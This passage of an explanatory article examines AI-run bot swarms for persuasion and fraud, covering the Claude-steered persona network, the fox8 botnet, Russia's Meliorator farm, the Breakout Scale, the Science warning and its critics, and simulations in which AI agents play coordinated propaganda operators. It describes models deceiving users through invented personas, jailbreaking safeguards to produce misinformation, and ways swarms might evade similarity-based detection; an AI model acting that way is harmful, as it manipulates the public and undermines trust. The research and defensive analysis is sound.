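# Swarms of AI-run accounts for persuasion and fraud

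## What a bot swarm is and how it differs from earlier bots

A bot swarm is a group of AI agents that run many false identities at once to persuade or defraud people. The agents keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal, adapt to the responses they get and need little human supervision. Automated accounts existed long before bot swarms, as did troll farms, where paid staff post under invented names. Language models can now make small decisions that staff used to make, such as which stranger to answer and in what tone.

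Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes one such group. An operator sold political influence to clients in several countries through more than a hundred accounts on X and Facebook. Each account had an invented persona with settled political views. The operator used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore real users' posts, and to write the comments in the appropriate language. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users before Anthropic banned the operator. Nothing they posted went viral. The operator preferred to push moderate opinions steadily over a long period.

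*Social engineering* means deceiving people into acting against their interest, as opposed to breaking into their machines. An *influence operation* is an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. A ministry that posts as a crowd of angry pensioners is running an influence operation, but posting under its own name is publicity. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* is the term that Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses for networks of accounts that work together and mislead people about who they are. Researchers also apply it to other companies' platforms, as in Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, which covers X, TikTok and Telegram.

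A *persona* is the invented identity that an account presents, including its name, history, opinions and writing style. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to memory and tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. A plain chatbot answers the question it is given, whereas an agent can read a feed, look up what its account wrote last week, and post. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision. Anthropic could cut off the operator of the hundred accounts because that person was using its service, but no developer can cut off someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

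### The five-part definition

The definition of a swarm used here comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in January 2026. A malicious AI swarm, in their sense, is a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keeps lasting identities and memory;
2. works towards shared objectives while varying tone and content;
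3. adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people say back;
4. operates with minimal human oversight;
5. can work across several platforms.

Older networks of false accounts relied on repetition. Their operators scheduled posts by hand or ran rigid scripts, and the number of similar posts and likes pushed a message up the platform's rankings. Independent people rarely post the same thing at the same moment, so investigators could look for accounts whose activity was too alike. AI agents that share an aim but vary nearly everything else leave much less of this evidence. An account that can recall last month's argument can also build a relationship with the person it argued with.

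Schroeder and colleagues compare AI swarms with the Internet Research Agency, the human-staffed Russian troll farm in St Petersburg. In its 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They don't call the operation a plain failure, since the agency also wanted to spread distrust. They argue that human staff are expensive, work at human speed and can try only so many variations of a message, and that AI agents would loosen all of these limits. Whether that would have changed the result in 2016 is unknown. The main harm they predict is synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree.

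In October 2026 Schroeder and a largely different team published a revised definition in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), aiming for one that researchers could test against evidence. They applied it to the risks facing African countries, particularly Mali and Ethiopia. The new definition drops the multi-platform condition and softens "minimal human oversight" to "some degree of operational autonomy". It also adds "collective agency", the system's ability to divide tasks among its agents, pass information between them and shift effort to where it is getting results. They treat all of these properties as matters of degree.

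The October paper is most useful for clarifying what does not count as a swarm: a large volume of AI-written political posts, a set of accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule, or a human team that uses a language model to help run many accounts.

Suppose one person runs 200 accounts to oppose a planned dam. If she has a model write 200 versions of her message and posts them all at noon, that is AI-assisted content. If each account has its own name, history and voice, but she still decides every morning what they will all push, they are centrally managed false personas. They become a swarm when, on their own, they switch from posting about fish to posting about water bills because those posts get more replies, and leave the argument with a local engineer to the one account he already trusts.

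### A ladder of autonomy

These distinctions can be arranged as a ladder, according to who decides what an account does next.

1. **Scripted bot.** Software posts, follows and reposts by fixed rules. A person wrote the rules and usually the messages as well.
2. **Human operator with AI text.** A language model writes, translates or rewords. A person, or a script that the person set up, still decides which account posts what and when.
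3. **Supervised agents.** Models choose the actions of individual accounts, including whom to answer and how, within aims and personas that a person has set and can change.
4. **Unsupervised agents.** The agents also revise their intermediate aims, share out the work and keep the campaign going by themselves.

Schroeder and colleagues have their own four-level ladder in the October paper. It leaves out scripted bots and splits the human-operated stage into two levels, AI-assisted content and, above it, coordinated personas. Their top level, swarms that revise their own goals, corresponds to unsupervised agents, and they treat it as speculative.

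"Semi-autonomous" means the third step, supervised agents. Anthropic used the word for the kind of operation it had found in 2025. It fits because the operator served the clients, created the personas and kept a separate set of narratives for each client, while Claude made the choices about likes, shares and comments. For mixed human and AI operations in general, the October paper predicts that people will supply strategic judgement, local language and cultural knowledge, and access to accounts. They may also supply credibility, as when an activist with a real following picks out AI-written material, edits it and posts it under their own name. All this skilled work is probably the hardest part of an operation to buy cheaply.

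The two definitions differ on how much autonomy a swarm needs. The *Science* definition excludes an operation whose owner checks every important decision, while the October definition includes supervised agents as long as they adapt and coordinate. The looser definition seems better for studying real campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, so the strict definition may leave nothing to study. AI developers do test for the possibility. For example, Anthropic's safety evaluations of its model Claude Opus 5 covered autonomous influence operations.

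### Two early cases: fox8 and the Russian bot farm

In early 2023, evidence that people were using language models to run false accounts was still mostly anecdotal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, then found a network of 1,140 such accounts on Twitter. They found it because the accounts had tweeted ChatGPT's stock reply to forbidden requests, in which it identified itself as an AI language model. The network's operator had not filtered these replies out.

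Yang and Menczer searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and 76 seemed to belong to people who were posting or sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers collected every account that linked to any of the three sites and named the network fox8, after one of them.

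The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted stolen selfies and mixed original tweets, replies and retweets in a way that looked natural for any single account. They looked much less natural as a group, because each had about 14 followers from inside the network, with little variation, whereas real follower counts are very uneven. Of the 1,205 tweets that exposed the network, 81% were refusals to write harmful or hateful content. That percentage can't be applied to the network's whole output, because abusive requests are the ones that produce refusals.

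Existing detectors did badly. Botometer, a widely used tool for spotting bots on Twitter, missed nearly all of the fox8 accounts. OpenAI's detector for AI-written text did better on a test set with equal numbers of fox8 bots and humans, reaching an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean that it caught every bot and raised no false alarms. But when Yang and Menczer ran it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815 of them as bots. They checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. They concluded that fox8 was likely "the tip of the iceberg", as other operators may be less careless. That is plausible, but one network found by accident isn't enough to estimate how many others exist.

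Although the fox8 accounts posted human-like text, they were relatively simple scripted bots. They followed pre-set rules and used ChatGPT only to write posts and replies.

The second case had the backing of the Russian state. The US Justice Department (2024) announced on 9 July that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to what it called an AI-enhanced bot farm. X had already removed many of the accounts on its own, and it suspended those that were still active. According to the unsealed affidavits, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had led the software's development since 2022. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the bot farm. In one typical post, a supposed resident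 of Minneapolis shared a video of President Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as "gifts" from the Russian forces that had liberated them from the Nazis.

The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory issued jointly with Canadian and Dutch agencies, describes how the software worked. Its control panel had a tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the ready-made actions for one or more souls, such as liking, reposting or commenting. The operator chose a type of persona, and the software filled in the location, politics and biography. One type of account had a full profile with AI-generated photos and did most of the posting. A second type had an almost empty profile and liked posts. A third type drew on existing data, gathered followers and amplified other accounts'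 messages. The software could answer direct messages but generally did not, because that required responding in real time.

The bot farm used AI mainly to create identities and tailor messages to them, and its accounts followed prepared scenarios. It belongs on the second step, with human operators and AI-generated text. It was active only on X, although the code contained references to Facebook and Instagram. The Russian developers avoided live conversation, which was a large part of what Claude did in the operation that Anthropic described nine months later.

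### The Breakout Scale

Neither US document contains an estimate of how many people the Russian accounts influenced. Such estimates are very hard to make because outsiders rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve and can't easily observe a change of mind. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts on Facebook, but this figure leaves out every other platform and doesn't show whether the posts affected anyone.

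In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed tracking how far a message travels, which is easier to observe. An investigator first identifies the insertion point, the community where the operation planted its message, and then any breakout moments, when people outside the operation carry the message into a new community. The investigator uses these to rate the operation from one to six.

| Category | Condition | Example from Nimmo |
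|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Spread on one platform, or presence on several platforms without spread | A pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Spread to new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
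| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in 2017 |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 hack and leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

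An operation's rating can rise or fall over time. The Internet Research Agency had little spread in 2014, reached Category Six in 2016 and was back to limited spread on a single platform by late 2019. Category Three tends to be brief, because a story spreading on several platforms soon attracts journalists. Hostile coverage also counts, since it can bring the message to a new audience.

The scale measures potential rather than actual impact. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told people to bring firearms, which made this a Category Six operation. Fewer than a dozen people turned up on one side and about 60 on the other, and nobody was hurt.

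A rating also does not depend on how much of the work AI did. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) puts a network of about 70 fabricated news sites, with hundreds of accounts to promote them, in Category Two because it found no spread beyond the network. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic got a higher rating, Category Four, because a local radio station broadcast its output every day, even though a person supplied the topics and talking points.

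*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality and has limits for those that don't depend on wide exposure. The hundred accounts that Claude steered are an example of the second kind, as their operator wanted long-running contact with real users and didn't try to go viral. Such an operation could change a fair number of minds and still get a low rating. Fraud hardly registers on the scale, since a scammer talking to one victim at a time has good reason to avoid publicity.

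## The 2026 warning in Science and the case against it

The *Science* article that contains the five-part definition of a swarm is mostly a warning. It is a policy article, and Schroeder and colleagues report no new experiment in it. The 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists, the journalist Maria Ressa and Filippo Menczer, who had helped to find the fox8 botnet. They reason from existing research to a forecast, in roughly these steps:

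1. Language models write persuasive, tailored text cheaply, and anybody can download an open-weight model.
2. Models with memory, planning and a way to communicate can act as a coordinated group while looking like unconnected people.
3. People decide what to believe partly by what others around them seem to believe.
4. Large platforms reward engagement and do little to establish who is posting.
5. Therefore whoever controls a swarm can make a view look widely held, shift opinion towards it and damage democratic debate.

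The evidence is strongest that language models can produce persuasive text cheaply. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, and deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. None of these cases involved a swarm. They also state as fact that people go by peer norms more than by evidence, though their argument requires only that people give some weight to apparent agreement. They are more careful about the harms, which they call "conditional claims that may materialize", especially on platforms that put engagement ahead of authenticity.

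### Five claimed advances

The article lists five ways in which AI agents would improve on older networks of false accounts.

| Advance | What a swarm could do | Documented or projected |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | One operator runs thousands of personas, which adapt locally and synchronise from time to time | Projected |
| Mapping of communities | Agents find receptive groups, follow their topics and tailor appeals to each | The authors cite existing systems; their use by swarms is projected |
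| Human-like mimicry | Varied slang, photos and posting times get past detectors that look for similarity | Partly documented: Botometer missed nearly all of the fox8 accounts |
| Self-optimisation | Agents test millions of small variations and spread the winners | Projected |
| Persistence | Accounts stay in a community for long periods and slowly shift its language and identity | Long-running accounts are documented; the cultural shift is projected |

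Self-optimisation looks the least convincing of these, because a swarm can improve only at what it can measure. Likes and replies arrive within minutes, but a change of mind usually leaves no trace online. A swarm that optimised for replies might only get better at annoying people. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could infer voting intentions from people's responses, but those inferences would be noisy at best.

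### Synthetic consensus and the arithmetic of dependent opinions

A swarm would create synthetic consensus by posting the same view in largely unrelated communities, worded the way each community talks, and using its accounts to add likes so the posts seem popular. Someone who sees the view among anglers, young parents and football fans might reasonably conclude that most people hold it.

Schroeder and colleagues connect this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's judgements can beat an expert's. This works only if the judgements are independent, because shared errors do not cancel out. The paper gives no formula for this, but a standard one from statistics shows how much information a crowd loses when its judgements are not independent.

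Suppose that *n* people each estimate the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size, and that the average correlation between two people's errors is *r*. The variance of the crowd's average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one person's estimate. For *m* fully independent people it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be worth as much as the crowd:

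*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If 100 voices are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), they count as 100 independent voices. At *r* = 0.2, a value chosen purely for illustration, they count as 100/20.8, or about 5. Adding more voices at the same correlation barely helps, since 1,000 of them still count as about 5, and the total can never exceed 1/*r*. Anyone who treats the 100 as independent will think the crowd's average is about four and a half times as precise as it is, even if none of the posts are false.

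Opinions in real crowds are correlated too, because neighbours read the same news, but the accounts in a swarm also look more independent than they are. When one operator runs them all, *r* is close to 1 and 100 accounts carry at most one person's information. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, describe swarms that stage debates, in which one persona raises doubts for the others to settle. Staged disagreement makes the accounts look less correlated, although the same operator still controls them.

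In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A swarm that posted only sound arguments would still be manipulating its readers, because they could inspect the arguments but not how many people were behind them. Simon's distinction doesn't show how much the apparent number of people sways readers.

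### Harassment, polluted training text and distrust

Mass harassment doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to pursue politicians, dissidents, academics, whistleblowers and journalists with abuse that adapts to the target's replies and looks spontaneous. The target may have withdrawn from public life before monitoring teams can tell the abuse from real criticism. They describe no case of a swarm doing this, so it remains a projection, but a fairly plausible one. A small swarm might be enough, because people under attack tend to read their own messages, whereas propaganda has to compete for strangers' attention.

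A second target is the training data of language models. In "LLM grooming", an operator floods the web with fabricated material so that future models will learn from it. Schroeder and colleagues say that this threat is "not theoretical". Their example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, has poor interfaces and attracts few human visitors. These features are good evidence that the operators intend the articles for web crawlers, but they don't show how much any model has learned from the network.

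*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, all without bylines, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

Falsehoods can also reach chatbots without a flood. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November. The tools had probably picked up the story through live web search, since two weeks is very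 little time to retrain a model. That route is faster than the one described in the *Science* article, but the damage should be easier to undo because a company can correct search results more easily than a trained model.

The third harm is loss of trust in real people. Once users know that machines may have written much of what they read, they may stop believing one another, and anyone can dismiss a critic as a bot. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure, because it spreads as much confusion as a successful deception.

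False accusations of this kind already work without a swarm. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, describes how hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit. Real operations make such claims easier to believe. In late August X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, points out that only 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy.

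Schroeder and colleagues also predict that swarms could split the public into groups with separate realities, drive attention back to celebrities and elites, discourage selected voters from voting, and spread enough doubt about courts and electoral commissions to make postponing an election acceptable. These outcomes are more remote, and some of them conflict, since a swarm that manufactures agreement across groups does the opposite of one that keeps groups apart. An operator could choose either, but a forecast that allows for both is hard to prove wrong. Schroeder and colleagues also name some forces that could limit swarms. People may move to smaller communities or rely more on accountable news outlets, and platforms lose money if users leave in disgust. They expect platforms to respond by keeping swarms at a tolerable level rather than eliminating them.

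### In what sense a swarm is a weapon

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia treat swarms as weapons in "cognitive warfare". They base the comparison on swarms' low cost, how easy it is to deny responsibility for them, their use by states and their effects on the target.

They argue that building disinformation systems now takes fewer resources than defending against them, though they give no figures for either. Their main evidence is a test of eight language models from 2025. They sent each model requests designed to get around its safeguards and counted how often it produced forbidden content. For misinformation, the rate ranged from 5.75% for Anthropic's model to 80% for an open-weight model whose safety training had been deliberately removed. The test shows that an operator can easily find a model that will write misinformation, but not that a group of agents can run a campaign or that anybody would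 believe the result.

They also describe a seven-day campaign of false claims about heart medication, which they say an autonomous system carried out. By their account, it reached more than 85,000 users, 347 real people repeated its claims, and searches for "natural heart supplements" rose by 35% in the target group. They call this a "demonstrated capability", but they don't explain who ran the campaign, whether it took place on live platforms, or how they separated its effects from ordinary changes in search traffic. If it was real, someone posted false medical advice in a forum for people with health anxiety, and they don't mention ethics approval. Without an explanation of where these figures came from, they shouldn't count as evidence.

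The claim about deniability is better supported. Login patterns and internet addresses may show a platform that a network operates from China, but DiResta notes that such signals do not always establish who runs it or whether the government directs it. Contractors put another layer between a state and its accounts, as they did before AI agents. The main change is that a contractor now needs fewer staff who might reveal the operation. An operator who uses an open-weight model also leaves no records with an AI developer.

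States are clearly interested, and not only the usual suspects:

- **China:** Leaked documents suggest that the company GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).
- **United States:** Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported that the US wanted machine-learning technology for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas. Twitter and Meta had already removed well over 100 accounts linked to the Pentagon by August 2022. Some of those had shared links to websites whose footers named US Central Command as the sponsor, as Lawfare recounts, so deniability is not automatic.
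- **NATO countries:** Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia want Western governments to develop offensive systems of their own, including models without safety training. Their report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent NATO's views.

The comparison is weakest on effects. Someone who fires a missile can usually find out whether it hit, but the operator of a swarm can count likes and still, like everyone else, have little idea whether the swarm changed anyone's opinion. This uncertainty makes the threat easy to exaggerate, which people who sell influence or defences against it have an interest in doing. It could also let real damage go unnoticed.

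### What Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign achieved

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the Russian influence campaign of 2016, which many people once credited with swinging the US presidential election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and again after the election. They collected the posts of every account each person followed, 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

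One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about 4 Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

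The researchers then compared each person's views before and after, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in policy positions, perceived polarisation or voting. Their central estimate for the vote was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. About 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, even a rise of 0.78 points among them would amount to about 0.16 points across the whole electorate.

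Eady and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. Users were not randomly assigned to see the posts, so hidden differences between them could mask an effect. The data cover only Twitter and show what could have appeared in a user's feed rather than what the user read. The researchers also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, thereby feeding distrust of the election.

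In their reply, Schroeder and colleagues point to the limits of the agency's human staff, and the claimed advances could address each failing of the 2016 campaign. Mapping communities could correct the choice of audience, cheap text generation could raise the volume, and testing could improve the messages.

That is a reason a swarm might do better, but not evidence that it would. Openly run campaigns already had good targeting and plenty of money in 2016. Eady and colleagues cite studies in which Facebook advertisements and campaign videos changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, and suggest treating this as an upper bound for the Russian accounts. Schroeder and colleagues could best reply that readers recognise an advertisement as one side's message but mistake a swarm for ordinary members of the public. Nobody has measured how much difference that makes in a real election.

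### Whether supply is the limit

Another objection is that misinformation was already plentiful, and its reach is limited by how much time people have to read it and whether they want to. On this view, if a machine produced ten times as many false posts, nobody would see most of them. Eady and colleagues note that exposure to fake news, like exposure to the Russian accounts, is concentrated among a small group of strong partisans. Many of these partisans presumably wanted to read fake news.

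People's willingness to talk also limits conversations with AI. Simon thinks turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the ability itself suggests. Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news feature.

A defender of the warning can reply that swarms reach people who don't seek them out, because their accounts join conversations that are already going on. The accounts that Claude steered did this with tens of thousands of real users. A swarm can also fake demand for its content, since platforms infer what people want from likes, replies and shares, and a swarm can produce all three. This helps the swarm only if the platform fails to discount the fake engagement.

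Recent evidence also suggests that an operation can capture attention. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University discuss their study of 11 invented stories about President Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, which a Russian campaign had spread on X over a year and a half. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used about him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count posts containing both his name and the word before and after the story appeared. On average, each story made up about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy in the following week.

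Linvill argues that the aim was to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. Politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion. If he is right, Eady and colleagues' finding of no change in attitudes doesn't settle whether such campaigns succeed, because synthetic consensus could influence officials and journalists without persuading voters. Still, a keyword count presumably includes posts that mock or debunk the story. The Russians also relied on influencers who already had followers. This partly supports the sceptics, because an audience was the hardest thing to get and a swarm of new accounts starts without one.

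### Whether greater output brings influence

Renée DiResta spent years analysing influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (5 October 2026), she accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns. She leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion because, as she wrote in a September essay, evidence of effort is not evidence of impact.

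Her example is a set of six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. Better production doesn't seem to have solved the problem of low engagement since. In 2026, a Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to build a convincing research institute, with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to be on it. Its posts still got little reach, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

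One reply is that likes are a poor measure for accounts meant to answer people in existing conversations. A more serious one is that far fewer people can now look for evidence of impact. Twitter gave researchers the data on the six networks on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. The takedown that X announced in August 2026 was its first public one in years. The Stanford observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. The loss of this work, which DiResta herself regrets, weakens any argument based on the lack of recent evidence of impact.

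Studies now find that AI out-argues skilled humans, and every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if this ability carried over to the real world, the effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Poor measurement and slow adoption could explain some of this absence, but those explanations become less convincing with every election in which capable models are freely available and nobody can find their effect on the result.

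## Two simulated campaigns: the USC experiment and IO Factory

Simulations let researchers test what difference false accounts make, which they can't do in a real election because they can't rerun it without those accounts. They build a small social network, fill it with AI agents that play ordinary users, add agents that play the operators of a campaign, and compare runs under different conditions. An experiment by researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and their partners tested whether AI agents coordinate without a person directing them. IO Factory, a larger system, ran whole campaigns against thousands of simulated users and measured how much their beliefs changed.

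The operators in such a simulation are language models, as they would be in a real swarm, so their behaviour is fairly direct evidence of what such agents do under similar instructions. The simulated audience is less realistic because it stands in for people.

### The USC experiment

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a platform modelled on X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators, instructed to act as state-sponsored staff, promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40, called organic agents, played ordinary users. The researchers drew the organic agents' profiles from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election, choosing half who shared the campaign's politics and half who opposed them.

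Each run lasted 50 steps. At each step an agent received up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from the rest. It could then post, reply, re-share, follow another account or stay silent. Each step took about an hour of computing, which helps explain the small population.

The researchers ran the simulation ten times in each of three conditions:

- Shared goal: each operator knew the aim of the campaign but not who else was working on it.
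- Known teammates: each operator also had the names of the other nine.
- Joint strategy: the operators knew their teammates and, every five steps, also read a report on how their posts had done. Each then proposed three recommendations. A separate agent counted the proposals and sent the five most popular back to everyone.

The table shows the main results. A cascade is a post plus all the re-shares and replies that stem from it. The maximum similarity score is 1, which for re-shares would mean that two accounts had re-shared exactly the same posts.

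| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint strategy | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 83% | 96% | 95% | – |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 47% | 64% | 73% | – |
| Similarity of re-shared posts | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the text they wrote | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Re-shares by organic agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |
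| Average cascade size | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 | – |

Most of the coordination appeared before the operators had a list of teammates. When they had only a shared goal, 83% of their re-shares went to one another. If they had re-shared at random from equally active accounts, about 18% would have, since 9 of the 49 other accounts were operators. The hashtag probably explains much of the difference. Only the operators knew it at first, so an agent that wanted to spread it would naturally find and re-share its teammates' posts.

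Reach increased modestly, with cascades about 17% larger in the joint-strategy condition than in the shared-goal condition. Some of that growth could have come from operators re-sharing one another's posts, but organic agents also re-shared the operators' posts more often. They didn't comment on those posts more often, and the audience was no more diverse. Organic agents who already agreed with the campaign adopted the hashtag faster and more widely than those who didn't.

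### Why knowing one's teammates was nearly enough

Orlando and colleagues were most struck by how little the strategy meetings added. Knowing which accounts were teammates produced about three quarters of the total gain in cascade size and all of the gain in re-shares within the group.

This may be because the agents copied what had worked for their teammates. In the logs from the known-teammates condition, one operator explained that it was re-sharing a post because several teammates had already done so, and another repeated a message that had done well earlier. If every agent does this, the group soon gathers around the same few posts without discussing anything.

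The meetings also produced rather obvious advice: boost successful posts, keep the message consistent, approach receptive users, promote one another and use the same key phrases. All ten operators were copies of one model with nearly the same instructions, so they would probably have thought of much of this without meeting. A team of people, or of different models, might gain more from meeting.

The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being ordered to help them. It therefore doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that simply knowing who is on the team is enough to produce this coordination. Besides names, the instructions in the known-teammates condition included orders to coordinate actively, a statement that this was not optional, and a request to always consider how to support teammates.

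Other work gives some reason to think the orders mattered. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* used a guessing game in which agents could not talk to each other. Groups without special instructions showed little coordinated alignment. Giving the agents personas and asking them to think about what the others might do changed how they coordinated.

An operator has no reason to care about this distinction, because names and orders both fit into a few lines of text. It matters more for platforms. Orlando and colleagues suggest that platform features which reveal who shares a goal may be enough to trigger highly organised behaviour. That would follow if awareness alone caused the behaviour, but establishing this would require a further experimental condition with names but no orders.

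They also ran a larger simulation to check whether the pattern holds in a bigger population. It had 100 operators and 400 organic agents and ran for 300 steps. Each agent had a 4% chance of acting at any step, so it got about 12 turns. Across the three conditions, the similarity of re-shared posts was 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40, and average cascade size was 2.22, 2.67 and 2.71. The order is almost the same as before, but the paper gives no spread for these figures, so the gap between 2.67 and 2.71 means little. Operators still made up a fifth of the population, so the larger run did not test the more realistic case of a few operators in a large crowd.

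### Better coordination made the accounts more alike

In *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, the university's announcement of the results, Ballon (2026) quotes co-author Luca Luceri as saying that automated campaigns could soon be "much harder to detect". The experiment gives some support to the opposite view, because the operators re-shared more of the same posts and wrote more similar text as they coordinated better. With a joint strategy, their re-shares were about three times as similar as those of the organic agents.

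Investigators look for this kind of likeness when they search for accounts that act together, and the researchers recommend in the same announcement that platforms do so too. The *Science* article predicted swarms that share an aim while varying nearly everything else, but these agents, which also shared an aim, varied rather little.

The strategy meetings added little to the size of cascades but accounted for more than half of the rise in re-share similarity, in both the small and the large simulation. An operator worried about detection might do better without them. Dropping both the meetings and the list of teammates would have reduced average cascade size by only about 14%, though the accounts would still have been more than twice as similar to each other as organic accounts were.

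Swarms may not always be detectable from similarities between their accounts. Nobody told these agents to avoid looking alike, and the simulated platform had no moderators and suspended no accounts, so there was no penalty for similarity. The experiment therefore shows only what the agents do by default. An operator could ask for more variety, though it is unknown how much reach the campaign would lose as a result.

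The organic agents are also an easy comparison group because they held opposing political views and had no common task. Real supporters of a candidate often share the same posts and repeat the same slogans. Platforms need to distinguish swarms from these supporters, but the simulation did not include any such group.

### IO Factory: one message from post to belief

The USC team measured what organic agents shared, which is weak evidence of what they believed. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a campaign through to a change in belief. Three of them, including Schroeder and Cha, had also worked on the *Science* warning.

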